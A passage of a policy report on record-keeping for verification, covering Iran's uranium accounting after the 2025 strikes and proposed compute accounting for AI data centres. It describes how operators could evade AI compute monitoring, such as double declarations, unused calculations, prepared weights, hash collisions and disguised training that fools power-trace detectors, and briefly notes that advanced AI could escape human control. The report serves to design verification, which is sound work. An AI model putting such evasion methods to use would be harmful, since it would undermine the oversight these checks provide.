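| From June 2025 | Reports on the bombed plants and their uranium | Iran has not sent them, and the attacks may have destroyed some plant records | Reports from Iran, access and new measurements |

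Outsiders can't tell whether Iran lost the records of the uranium metal, destroyed them, never wrote them or is withholding them. The IAEA knew that the 2021 recordings existed because its own equipment had made them, so it could ask for them specifically, and Iran could not plausibly claim that it had nothing to hand over. If no camera was running in a workshop in 2023, Iran cannot now provide footage of it, even if it cooperates fully.

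The bombing also exposed a weakness in leaving source data at the plant. The IAEA still has Iran's earlier reports in Vienna, so the book inventory survived the attacks. The weighing slips, calibration records and sample analyses that support it may have been destroyed, unless Iran kept copies elsewhere.

### The dispute over resuming inspections

In a letter of 2 February 2026, Iran told the IAEA that attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable", and inconsistent with its essential security. That November it added that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the US president was publicly threatening its nuclear sites. Iran reaffirmed, however, that it would resume its obligations when legal and actual conditions permitted. Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reports that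 Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, said holding Iran responsible for the disruption reversed cause and effect.

The IAEA maintains that the agreement remains in force and that Iran cannot suspend it under any circumstances. The agency accepts that the attacks created an unprecedented situation, and Grossi has said repeatedly that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities. But the United States, Britain, France and Germany said in a statement that, according to Grossi, no technical reason now prevents access (quoted in Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). These governments are not neutral, since the United States bombed the sites and all four are pressing Iran to let inspectors back in.

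Iran's security objection is strongest against telling anyone where the uranium is. A full report would be a list of targets if it leaked, and Iran has also complained of an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. The IAEA has reason to worry about leaks too, since it has found that Iran obtained confidential agency documents, including questions that inspectors planned to ask. The objection is much weaker against preserving records, because Iran could promise, without disclosing any locations, to keep every plant ledger, cylinder list and stored recording until inspectors return.

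In September 2026 the IAEA Board reported Iran to the Security Council, the first referral in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. At a Council meeting in October, Grossi asked Iran for immediate access. By 13 November he was proposing "technical and gradual measures" that would let inspectors return, while the IAEA repeated that it could not conclude that no declared material had been diverted.

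### Accounting for the enriched uranium

The IAEA's last estimate of Iran's enriched uranium is for 13 June 2025, the day the attacks began.

| Form and enrichment | Uranium on 13 June 2025 (kg) |
|---|---|
| Uranium hexafluoride, up to 2% | 2,391.1 |
| Uranium hexafluoride, up to 5% | 6,024.4 |
| Uranium hexafluoride, up to 20% | 184.1 |
| Uranium hexafluoride, up to 60% | 440.9 |
| Other chemical forms | 834.4 |
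| Total | 9,874.9 |

The 440.9 kg enriched to 60% causes the most concern. It contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities, and would need relatively little further enrichment to reach the 90% typical of weapons.

The IAEA based the estimate on information from Iran up to 12 June, its own earlier verification and the plants' past operating records. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 60% material. The other 8.0 kg was presumably recent production that they had not yet measured, which the agency could estimate from the operating records. Even if none of that 8.0 kg existed, the total would fall by less than 2%. Operating records were therefore good enough to estimate production during a short gap between inspections.

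They cannot account for the period since then. The IAEA normally verifies this kind of material every month, but by mid-November 2026 it had not done so for 17 months. Iran had stored some of its 20% and 60% uranium in a tunnel complex at Isfahan, and in February 2026 the IAEA reported that commercial satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic near the entrance. Such images can show a lorry arriving but not what it carries. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* considered it likely that the 60% stock had survived the June strikes, but this is a judgement about the attacks, not a measurement.

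Inspectors could measure much of this stock again, which they could not do for a lost year of centrifuge production. Suppose they found 400.0 kg of the 60% uranium. The material unaccounted for (MUF) would be 440.9 − 400.0 = 40.9 kg, containing about 24.5 kg of uranium-235, or almost one significant quantity. Some of it might have leaked from broken cylinders, some might still be under rubble, and someone might have removed the rest. Measuring the 400.0 kg more precisely would not help much in deciding between these explanations.

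To trace missing uranium, inspectors would need records of each cylinder's number, weight and enrichment, where it was before the attacks and who moved it afterwards. If the records showed that the missing uranium had been in three particular cylinders, inspectors could look for fragments and uranium deposits where those cylinders had stood. If Iran could supply only a total, inspectors would have little idea where to search.

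Under the least demanding reading of the five-year rule, some of these records are already old enough to discard. Iran began enriching uranium to 60% in April 2021, so its first production records passed the five-year mark in April 2026, when the IAEA still could not locate the uranium they cover. Under a rule like Euratom's, Iran would have to keep them until at least five years after the material left the plant.

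## Compute accounting: the records proposed for AI data centres

No international inspectorate checks how AI companies use their computers. Researchers have proposed such checks because governments may one day agree to limit AI development. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that advanced AI could make it easier to build weapons of mass destruction, or could escape human control, and that risks on this scale can lead even rivals to cooperate. But a state that restrained its own AI work would want evidence that its rival was complying, because if the rival secretly carried on, the state would fall behind and still face the danger.

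An agreement might cap the computing used to train one AI model, or require safety tests before a company offers a model to millions of people. To check compliance with either rule, a verifier first has to know what the chips were doing. Large AI projects use thousands of specialised chips for months, in buildings that need a great deal of power and cooling. Baker and colleagues consider chips the least intrusive thing to account for, because data and algorithms take up very little space and electricity has many other uses.

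The United States could use similar checks sooner, to enforce its export controls on AI chips. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) suggest auditing how much computing foreign cloud providers (companies that rent out chips) supply to each customer. The audits would matter if the US government required these providers to limit that supply as a condition of buying American chips. As of July 2026, US export rules did not directly regulate access to chips through the cloud.

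### Total use, declared uses and the remainder

In compute accounting, a verifier estimates how much computing a set of chips did, checks the operator's declared uses, and examines any computing those uses don't account for. The method resembles a nuclear material balance, although computing leaves no stock to measure at the end of the period.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the procedure from the operator's side. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did and lets a verifier check it. The operator then argues that the unverified chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip running for one hour) are too few for a violation. The verifier can clear some chip-hours without knowing what the chips did. For example, a group of 128 chips with only a slow connection to the outside could still answer users' questions but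 could not exchange data fast enough to take part in a large training run.

Baker and colleagues set out three ways to compare total and declared use:

- The verifier counts the active chip-hours and calculates how many the declared work would have needed if it ran efficiently.
- The verifier estimates the number of arithmetic operations from the chips' power draw and compares it with the number the declared work required.
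- The verifier checks whether each chip's pattern of power use or data traffic fits its declared job.

All three cover only the data centres a state has declared. A hidden data centre would not appear in the account, just as an undeclared enrichment plant does not appear in a uranium ledger. Baker and colleagues treat finding hidden chips as a separate task, which would involve tracing chips from the factory onwards.

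### A month at one data centre

Engineers count AI computing in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one calculation such as an addition or a multiplication. Avellar and Grunewald give this formula for a customer's total:

Compute (FLOP) = peak FLOP per second × utilization × active seconds × number of chips

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak rate that it achieves in use. It is well below 100% in practice, partly because chips spend time waiting for data.

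Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each with a peak rate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and runs them for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds, at 40% utilization:

10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 2,592,000 × 10,000 = 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The operator declares uses that add up to 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The remainder is 8.7 × 10²³ FLOP, about 8% of the total, or roughly what 840 of the chips could do in the month. It could be a secret project or the result of a small error in the utilization figure.

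| Utilization | Estimated total (FLOP) | Remainder after declared uses (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 9.07 × 10²⁴ | −4.3 × 10²³ |
| 40% | 1.04 × 10²⁵ | 8.7 × 10²³ |
| 45% | 1.17 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 × 10²⁴ |

At 35%, the operator seems to have declared more computing than its chips performed. At 45%, nearly a fifth of the total is unexplained. Five such months would leave 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP unexplained, more than the 10²⁵ threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

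An uncertainty of five percentage points either way is modest, since Baker and colleagues report that utilization can vary from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the type of work, the hardware and the software. The operator's monitoring may give a precise figure, but the operator is the party under suspicion. If nobody has measured utilization, Avellar and Grunewald would let the provider combine billed chip-hours with a default value or estimate the computing from power use. With a default of 40%, the remainder in the example would depend mainly on how close the data centre's actual utilization was to 40%.

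Power meter readings are harder to dispute, and inspectors could seal the meters and read their logs on site. But the number of operations a chip performs per unit of energy depends on the type of calculation, the amount of data it moves, its clock speed and its cooling. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's report that its chips' output varied by 1–2% with the time of day during Llama 3 training. A variation of that size in the example would be 1 to 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

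A cautious verifier could assume that the declared work ran as efficiently as good engineers could manage. This leaves little room to hide anything, but it can make an honest operator look guilty. Suppose the verifier assumes 45% and the operator's software achieved about 37%. The declared work took nearly all of the month's 7.2 million chip-hours, but the verifier would calculate that it needed only 5.9 million, leaving 1.3 million unexplained. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help the operator improve its software, perhaps for payment. They acknowledge that this would mean transferring technology, which rival states may be reluctant to do.

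### Recomputation

Even a perfect count of operations would not fully show how the compute was used, because chips often do the same calculation twice. In training, the chips pass a batch of data forward through the model, then work backwards to calculate how to adjust its weights, the numbers it learns. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, but storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and have the chips recalculate them.

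This is called recomputation, and it can be substantial. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a developer declares a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, but the chips perform 1.5 × 10²⁵. If the verifier makes no allowance for recomputation, an honest developer has 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to explain. If the verifier allows every developer an extra 50%, a dishonest one could avoid recomputation and use the 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for something else. In the monthly example, if the 40% includes repeated operations, recomputation of just 9% would account for the whole remainder.

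Baker and colleagues propose limiting how many operations the chips may perform for each operation the work requires. The strictest limit would ban recomputation, which would make training substantially less efficient. It would affect inference (running a finished model to answer users) less, because inference does not normally involve recomputation.

An operator could also inflate its declarations by declaring the same job twice, or by submitting code with calculations whose results are never used, and claim credit for operations that its chips never performed. A verifier could search for duplicates, inspect the code with software, and check whether a model performs as well as models with its declared training normally do. Baker and colleagues consider the unused calculations the hardest of these tricks to counter.

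### Who would keep the records

The proposals rely on many kinds of record but say almost nothing about how long anyone should keep them.

| Record | Who would hold it | Proposed retention period |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory, with serial numbers and locations | Data centre owner, and perhaps a government registry | None |
| Allocation logs, showing who had which chips and when | Cloud provider | None |
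| Billing records | Cloud provider | None |
| Utilization and power data | Cloud provider, or sensors that the verifier trusts | None |
| Signed workload receipts | Operator, perhaps with a count on each chip | None |
| Saved model states and training data | AI developer or data centre operator | No fixed period; possibly days for sensitive data |
| Data entering and leaving the data centre | Operator; the verifier holds digital fingerprints | Whatever the agreement requires |

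Avellar and Grunewald describe the most practical system, since they chose methods the US government could introduce within about a year. The cloud provider would compile allocation logs and billing or usage records for each customer, with utilization or power data where available. It would calculate each customer's total, check the sum of these totals against all the chip-hours it had billed, and report twice a year to the Bureau of Industry and Security or an accredited auditor.

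Avellar and Grunewald do not specify how long the provider must keep its logs. Reporting twice a year implies a minimum of about six months, because the provider needs January's logs to compile a report in July. If it deleted them after filing, the Bureau would have a total for each customer but no way to recalculate it. Similarly, the IAEA would have only a batch weight if a plant threw away its laboratory sheets. They also warn that a customer could spread its work over several cloud providers so that no single report looked large. They suggest that providers share information to detect this, which would work best if all of them kept their logs for the same length of time.

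The inventory supplies the number of chips in the formula. US export rules on record-keeping do not cover inventory logs, although data centres with a special authorisation to receive chips must keep these logs and report twice a year. Inventories can also be faked. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used non-working replicas, with manufacturer's labels and serial numbers, to stand in for servers that had already left.

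Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether the equipment works in addition to reading its labels. The Bureau could also demand randomly chosen chips by serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship them. Even an honest owner's inventory changes, because chips break. In one set of 1,056 chips that Avellar and Grunewald cite, staff replaced about 0.45% a year, which would be about 45 chips a year in the example.

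A signed workload receipt would be better evidence than an ordinary log. In Baker and colleagues' version, secure software on the chip issues a digitally signed certificate of what the chip ran, which makes later changes detectable. An operator could still withhold a receipt. To prevent this, each chip could keep a protected count of the receipts it had issued, or each receipt could include the chip-hours used, so that the verifier could compare the sum of those hours with the total.

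Saved model states and user data are much more sensitive, because a company's model is among its most valuable secrets and users' questions may contain medical or classified information. Some AI companies already promise certain customers not to retain their data. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that the storage period for sensitive data "could be short (perhaps days)", especially if the verifier finds no discrepancy. They also suggest storing only a random sample, or letting large customers keep their own data. Deleting the data within days would protect users well, but the verifier would have to choose its samples and ask its questions almost immediately.

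Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a way to keep the data secret for longer. Devices at the edge of the data centre would calculate a hash of everything that enters or leaves, a short string of digits that changes if the data changes. The verifier would receive only the hashes, and the operator would have to store the data "for as long as the agreement requires". If the verifier later challenged a hash, the operator would have to send the matching data to a secure facility for checking. Nobody can turn a hash back into the original data, so if the operator had deleted the data, the verifier would know that something was missing but not what.

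Storage would be fairly cheap. Cankaya and colleagues assume a data centre with 100,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, with 200 bytes of data per token. That comes to about 1,260 petabytes, or 1.26 billion gigabytes, a year. The hard drives would cost around €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. The estimate is deliberately high, and they expect that better data management could cut the volume by several orders of magnitude.

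Traffic between the chips inside a data centre is far heavier. Baker and colleagues estimate that recording all of it would fill a one-terabyte drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds at each measuring point. A verifier would have to sample the traffic or analyse it immediately, so most of it would never be stored.

### Re-running part of the work

A developer might declare in a register that it trained a certain model on 2,000 chips for a week. To test this, a verifier can repeat some of the training. Developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during a run. The verifier picks two neighbouring checkpoints at random, starts from the earlier one, and trains with the same data, code and settings. A close match between the result and the later checkpoint is good evidence that the developer did that stretch of training as declared. For inference, the verifier can re-run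 a random sample of users' questions and compare the answers.

Re-running is economical because a small sample can reveal quite rare falsehoods. If a share p of the records is false and the verifier checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of exposing an operator that had falsified one record in a thousand. The total number of records doesn't affect the result, so a very large data centre needs no more checks than a small one. But the operator must still have every record the verifier might pick. If a developer has deleted every second checkpoint, each test of its training takes about twice as much computing, and if it has deleted the training data, the verifier can't repeat the training at all.

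A re-run can succeed even when the developer's account of the training is false. The developer might submit "training" code that overwrites the weights with values prepared in advance, or join together pieces of different runs. To make this harder, the verifier can require random starting weights and a random order of training data, and can test whether each checkpoint has memorised its most recent training data. Baker and colleagues report that these defences have had only limited testing. The data order also cannot be fixed in advance when a model generates its own training data as it learns.

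Honest work can also fail to match, because chips round their results and the rounding can depend on the order in which they add numbers. According to Cankaya and colleagues, many systems already give exactly repeatable answers if the hardware, software and batch size stay the same, and in 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released code that does this for a large commercial model. To rely on this repeatability, the operator must log which questions the chips processed together in each batch, the software versions, how the chips divided the work, and the random seeds (the starting values for random choices). Without the list of batches, an honest operator might fail to reproduce its own results.

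Both sides would also need a computing centre they trusted to do the re-running without leaking secrets. Scher and Thiergart estimated that re-running would take one to five years to develop, but thought data centres could start keeping detailed registers of training within a year. The records could therefore exist well before anyone could check them properly.

### What researchers have tested

In the most direct recent test, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor around the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. The chip sat idle, ran inference on a small language model, or trained one, sometimes with the training disguised in one of five ways. Kimpson built the detector from recordings of permitted work alone, and it flagged anything different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches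 that contained prohibited training. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds.

There was one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. That is a good result for one chip, although one alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably. If each of the 10,000 chips in the earlier example gave false alarms that often, the verifier would receive more than 1,000 an hour.

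The detector also depended heavily on the recordings of permitted work that Kimpson used to set it up. When these left out idle periods, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time that the chip was idle, which made the mistake obvious. Adding 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 stretches used to set the alarm threshold was more dangerous, because the detector then missed one form of hidden training completely and gave no sign of a fault. Testing it with openly declared training did not reveal the problem, because it still detected training that ran alone.

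These reference recordings have much the same role as the calibration data for a plutonium tank. If a verifier suspects years later that an operator hid some training in them, it will need the original recordings to check.

Other experiments in 2026 trained detectors on examples of both permitted and prohibited work. Kimpson reports that Gargiulo and Kulp distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy on types of model their detector had not seen, and that Rahman and Tajdari reached 98% across nine types of chip. In Rahman and Tajdari's study, detection fell to 43% against one disguise that the detector had not learned. Kimpson did not test an operator who adapted its disguise to the detector, so the better results may not hold against a determined cheat. All three studies concern the kind of work a chip is doing, which would help with the third method of accounting above, but they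 do not measure a data centre's total FLOP.

Signed records have progressed mainly where developers want to cooperate. *AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a working prototype that produces signed records of training jobs, but only for tasks with images or tabular data. The platform signs everything with a single key of its own, so outsiders have to trust it. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a public leaderboard to which developers can stream their training runs for a lightweight check, though it can also list unverified runs. For inference, *Beyond Training* (2026) found no company selling a system that issues a certificate linking each answer to its question and model, and rated the idea "Requires R&D".

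The fingerprinting devices that Cankaya and colleagues propose are still a design. Their components exist, and similar equipment already monitors trading on stock exchanges, but nobody has validated the complete system. Tests of individual parts of compute accounting have been promising, but nobody has demonstrated the whole approach on a large data centre whose operator is trying to cheat.

### Retention periods in the EU's AI Act

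The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does set retention periods, though for other purposes. Under Articles 19 and 26, companies that supply or use high-risk AI systems must keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. Article 18 requires suppliers to keep technical documentation for ten years after a system goes on the market or into service. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as software for selecting job applicants, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The logs record how a high-risk system behaved, so they would be of little use for working out what 10,000 chips did in a month.

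The Act's rules for general-purpose models, which took effect in August 2025, are more relevant. Developers must document the computing they used for training, for example in FLOP. If a developer is based outside the EU, Article 54 requires its EU representative to keep a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. The declared total should therefore survive for a decade, but the Act sets no such period for the allocation logs, power data and checkpoints that a verifier would need to check that total.

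## What carries over from nuclear records to AI compute

People who want international rules for AI have long looked to the IAEA as a model. *The nuclear analogy in AI governance research* (Hatz, 2026) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November 2026 that governments need common methods to verify AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). He named nuclear energy, aviation and medicine as technologies that people trust because somebody held their makers to account.

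*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) treats the nuclear regime as one model for a system that would trace chips, cap the computing used in a training run and audit compute logs afterwards. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) borrows the narrower idea that monitoring equipment does not have to be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence, which is also how IAEA seals work.

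Others doubt the comparison between nuclear technology and AI. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) argued that IAEA methods would fail because AI is mostly intangible software. Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy told Lenta.ru in October 2026 that an IAEA for AI was unlikely because the technology's spread is hard to control. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) makes the objection that matters most to an inspector, which is that the IAEA can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, but nobody can measure an AI model's capabilities in this way. Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but they can't prove that it lacks one.

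This is a good argument against expecting inspectors to certify that a model is safe, but a weaker one against compute accounting, which deals with chips and electricity. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, argued that where AI development needs thousands of specialised chips, preparation could reduce the difficulties to a level already handled in nuclear verification. Still, 10²⁵ FLOP lacks the fairly definite military meaning that 8 kg of plutonium has.

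Comparing individual practices therefore seems better than accepting or rejecting the whole analogy. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) does this for 24 of the IAEA's tools. The same approach works for record-keeping.

### The practices that fit

A material balance area works because the operator can measure everything that crosses its boundary. A data centre has a similar boundary, since chips arrive and leave by lorry, and power and data come in through cables that someone can meter. But one training job can run in several data centres, each of which would account for only part of it. Each data centre could record the job under the same name, as a shipper and a receiver both record a batch, so that a verifier could match the entries. Ansari notes that cloud providers already collect chip-hours, power draw and network use for billing. But these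 records cover one provider at a time, and they omit companies that run their own chips.

The division between reports and records also carries over to AI compute. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a second processor, sealed in with the AI chip, that could certify how the chip was working. Software could combine the figures from many chips into one statement, for example that a model took less than a certain number of FLOP to train, without revealing the exact number. Such a statement would contain even less detail than a material balance report. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors read power meter logs on site under the owner's supervision, as the IAEA does with its own devices.

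Iran's case is a reason to send the summaries out quickly, since its earlier reports were already safe in Vienna when the bombing began. The twice-yearly reports that Avellar and Grunewald propose would leave up to six months of computing unreported at any time, whereas states must report changes in nuclear material within 30 days of the end of each month.

In both fields, calibration data should be kept with results so that errors found later can be corrected. A verifier who estimates computing from electricity multiplies the energy used by the number of operations the chips perform per unit of energy. If the second figure were 5% too low, the verifier would miss about 5 × 10²³ of the example data centre's 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP each month, or about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. Correcting the error later would require the original test measurements and a record of the chip type, software and cooling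 used. If the operator had discarded them, the verifier could only test similar equipment and assume that it behaved the same way.

An AI agreement would also need a declared starting inventory. The US government holds export licence applications and shipping records for chips, but Avellar and Grunewald say these reflect cumulative shipments, not what is on a site today. A verifier could start with the shipped total, subtract the chips the owner can prove it scrapped or resold, and compare the result with a physical count.

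None of these sources proposes an opening list of models, but nuclear practice suggests one would be useful. Without one, a developer caught with an undeclared model could claim to have trained it before the agreement began. If every developer had to register its existing models on the first day, it would at least have to explain any model missing from the list.

### What an inspector could still find years later

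*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) says that inspectors at a data centre would find no physical traces to distinguish permitted from prohibited computing. This is true once the computation has finished. While a chip is running, its electric current reveals a good deal about the computation, as Kimpson's experiment showed, but someone has to record the current at the time.

| Question asked years later | Evidence at a nuclear plant | Evidence at an AI data centre |
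|---|---|---|
| What is there now? | Weights and samples of the stock | A count of working chips; stored models |
| How much did the site produce? | Waste, tails, hold-up, reactor graphite | Logs and power readings |
| When did it do so? | Decay of plutonium-241 into americium-241 | Dates in files, which the operator may be able to change |
| What was the work for? | Isotopes and chemical form | Surviving models, code and data |
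| Did anything leave? | A smaller stock; the receiver's measurements | Network records, because copying a model leaves the original intact |

When a nuclear balance is ambiguous, the IAEA often calls for a new physical inventory of the plant, which Baker and colleagues note is slow and expensive. At Tokai, much of the missing plutonium was still in the waste tanks years later. Recounting 10,000 chips, however, tells a verifier only the most computation they could have done. In the example, that is 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP a month at the chips' peak rate, about two and a half times the estimated actual use.

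A surviving model gives some evidence of past computing. Its file shows the number of weights but not the number of tokens the developer trained it on. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations (FLOP) per weight for each token of training text. Suppose inspectors find an undeclared model with 100 billion weights. Training it would have taken about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP with 2 trillion tokens, or 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP with 17 trillion. Failed experiments also take computing, and the developer may have deleted the results.

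A material balance also does not work for models, because a company can send a model abroad and still have it, whereas a plant that ships a kilogram of plutonium has a kilogram less. An earlier version of Hatz's review, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), reports a similar warning from Sastry and colleagues, who found no direct nuclear parallel to the release of a trained model. They also noted that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive.

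A running count of operations on each chip, which the owner could not reset, would be the closest equivalent to the graphite in North Korea's reactor. Ansari reports that Nvidia's H100 chips already count their floating-point operations, but these counters were designed for debugging, and an owner might be able to interfere with them through the chip's firmware. Ansari cites an estimate that secure counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Petrie and colleagues think their design could support a claim that nobody had ever trained a model above a given size on a particular set of chips. A lifetime count would survive the deletion of every log, but like the graphite, it would give a total without showing what the work was for.

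### Repeating old work

Re-running a calculation is the closest equivalent in AI verification to re-measuring old nuclear material. It requires chips and software that can still reproduce the old result, as well as the saved checkpoints and settings required by Scher and Thiergart's method.

Saved seeds and batch lists remove some obstacles to repeating inference exactly, but they don't prevent differences in rounding. The simplest remedy Baker and colleagues suggest is whole-number arithmetic, which gives the same sum in any order. This should be especially helpful with old records, since newer chips may well add numbers in a different order. But the original run has to use whole-number arithmetic, because an inspector can't introduce it years later.

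The model itself may no longer be available. Ku and Siddiqui (2026), in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, find a median of about 16 months between release and retirement for 22 models that three companies had retired or scheduled for retirement. A company may keep a retired model's weights privately, but the EU's rules on keeping logs and documents do not require it to keep the model in working order.

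An inspector also cannot simply check a log by running the replacement model, because an accurate log could easily fail that test. Ku and Siddiqui compared several models' answers to 50 cases that each called for approval or refusal. One model, which the hosting company Groq had recommended as a replacement for another, reversed 19 of the other model's 50 decisions (38%). The models ran with different settings, which may account for part of the difference.

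All the materials for a re-run therefore need the same retention period. If a company keeps its users' questions for five years but deletes the weights after 16 months, nobody can check after that whether the declared model produced the answers.

### Hashes lodged with an inspector

Detailed logs can reveal how a company trains its models, who its customers are and what they ask. An operator can give an inspector a hash of a log file, which commits the operator to the log's contents without disclosing them. The hash would work much like a seal on a container.

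Suppose the operator closes its log for January 2026 and runs it through a public formula such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a code of 64 letters and digits. The operator keeps the log and sends only the code to the inspector, who dates and stores it. If the inspector asks to see the log in 2029, the operator produces it at a secure site and they run it through the formula again. Changing even one digit in the log would almost certainly give a different code.

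Ku and Siddiqui did this on a small scale with their list of retired models. One of them calculated the SHA-256 hash of the data file the other had supplied, and it matched the published hash. They point out that the match confirmed that the file was unchanged but gave no further evidence for the release dates in it. Similarly, if a log was false when it was hashed, a matching hash would show only that the log had not changed since then.

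An outsider could work out a short entry, such as a customer's name and a number of chips, by hashing every likely combination until one matched. To prevent this, the operator can add a long, secret random number to each entry before hashing it. The operator can also build a Merkle tree by hashing each entry separately, then combining the hashes in pairs, and the pairs in pairs, until a single hash remains to give the inspector. With a million entries, the operator can later prove that one of them belonged to the log by disclosing that entry, its random number and about 20 hashes.

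If North Korea had lodged hashes of its 18,000 pages of records as it wrote them, it could not have rewritten the records later to fit the discrepancies that the IAEA had found. However, an inspector holding only hashes could not make an operator hand over the files, just as the IAEA could not obtain the recordings that Iran kept.

Hash formulas can also become insecure over time. In 2004 researchers found a way to make two different files with the same hash under MD5, a formula then in wide use. An operator could use such a weakness to prepare a true log and a false one in advance, lodge their shared hash, and decide later which log to show. Operators that keep records for decades would have to lodge new hashes under a stronger formula before the old one became unsafe.

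Baker and colleagues also suggest using hashes to reduce the amount of data stored. The verifier would pick a random sample of the hashes, without seeing the data, and the operator would keep only the data behind those. Choosing the sample after the work is finished would be safest, because an operator that knew the choice in advance could follow the rules only for the sampled work. Sampling is good for detecting widespread falsification but poor for investigating a single incident, which the sample will probably not include.

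### Twelve months of small gaps

In the monthly example, the chips did 8.7 × 10²³ FLOP more than the declared work required. If the same gap appears every month for a year, the total is:

12 × 8.7 × 10²³ = 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is slightly more than the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer could do that much training by running about 840 of the 10,000 chips on a secret project all year.

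The sum may also be the result of estimation error. Suppose the standard error of the utilization estimate is five percentage points, or 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP a month. The error in the sum depends on whether the monthly errors are independent, as with the ten yearly balances at the example plutonium plant.

| Months added together | Unexplained computing (FLOP) | In standard errors, if errors are independent | In standard errors, if one bias affects every month |
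|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.7 × 10²³ | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 5.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 12 | 1.04 × 10²⁵ | 2.3 | 0.7 |

If the errors are independent and the verifier investigates anything above two standard errors, the running total first reaches that level after nine months. By then, an operator that has to keep logs for only six months could have discarded those from the first three months.

Suppose the verifier waits for the full year and starts asking questions in early January. It still has the monthly totals, but the operator has logs only for July to December, which cover half of the sum. The verifier might find from these logs that the chips' true utilization was 36.7%, not 40%, which would remove the gap for those six months. The same mistake could well explain the gap for January to June, but the operator may have been running different software then. Nobody can tell without the logs,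 so 5.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP would remain in doubt.

Operators must also keep logs long enough for the verifier to finish its inquiries. If the report for the second half of the year arrives at the end of January and the inquiry takes until July, the operator must keep the previous January's logs for about 18 months. A five-year retention period would leave ample time and also let the verifier look for gaps too small to stand out in one year.

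### When the period should begin

Like paragraph 53 of INFCIRC/153, a five-year rule for AI would raise the question of when the five years start. Suppose a data centre logs a training job in January 2026. The developer releases the model in July 2026 and withdraws it in November 2027, and the data centre scraps the chips in January 2032. The five years could start on any of these four dates.

| Retention rule | Operator may discard the log |
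|---|---|
| Six months from the record's date | July 2026 |
| Five years from the record's date | January 2031 |
| Five years after the developer withdraws the model | November 2032 |
| Five years after the chips leave | January 2037 |
| Five years after the last copy of the model is deleted | Possibly never |

Keeping the log for as long as the chips are present looks most like the Euratom rule, under which operators keep records while the material is present because someone can still compare the two. But a chip in 2031 holds nothing of the work it did in 2026, so an inspector could not compare it with the log. The rule makes more sense for records of the chip itself, such as its serial number, movements and efficiency tests, because an inspector could check these against the chip.

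A model is more like stored plutonium, because it lasts and people can still use it. But it is hard to say when that use ends. A developer may withdraw a model from sale but keep using it privately, or use its outputs to train a successor. If the developer has published the weights, other people may keep copies forever, and the final five years of record retention would never begin, much as with spent fuel in a repository.

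Tying every log to a model has a more basic problem. The rule would not cover computing that the operator has not connected to any declared model, which is the computing that worries a verifier. A retention period that runs from the record's date is crude, but it applies to all computing, including work whose purpose the operator has not disclosed.

### Arguments for short and long retention

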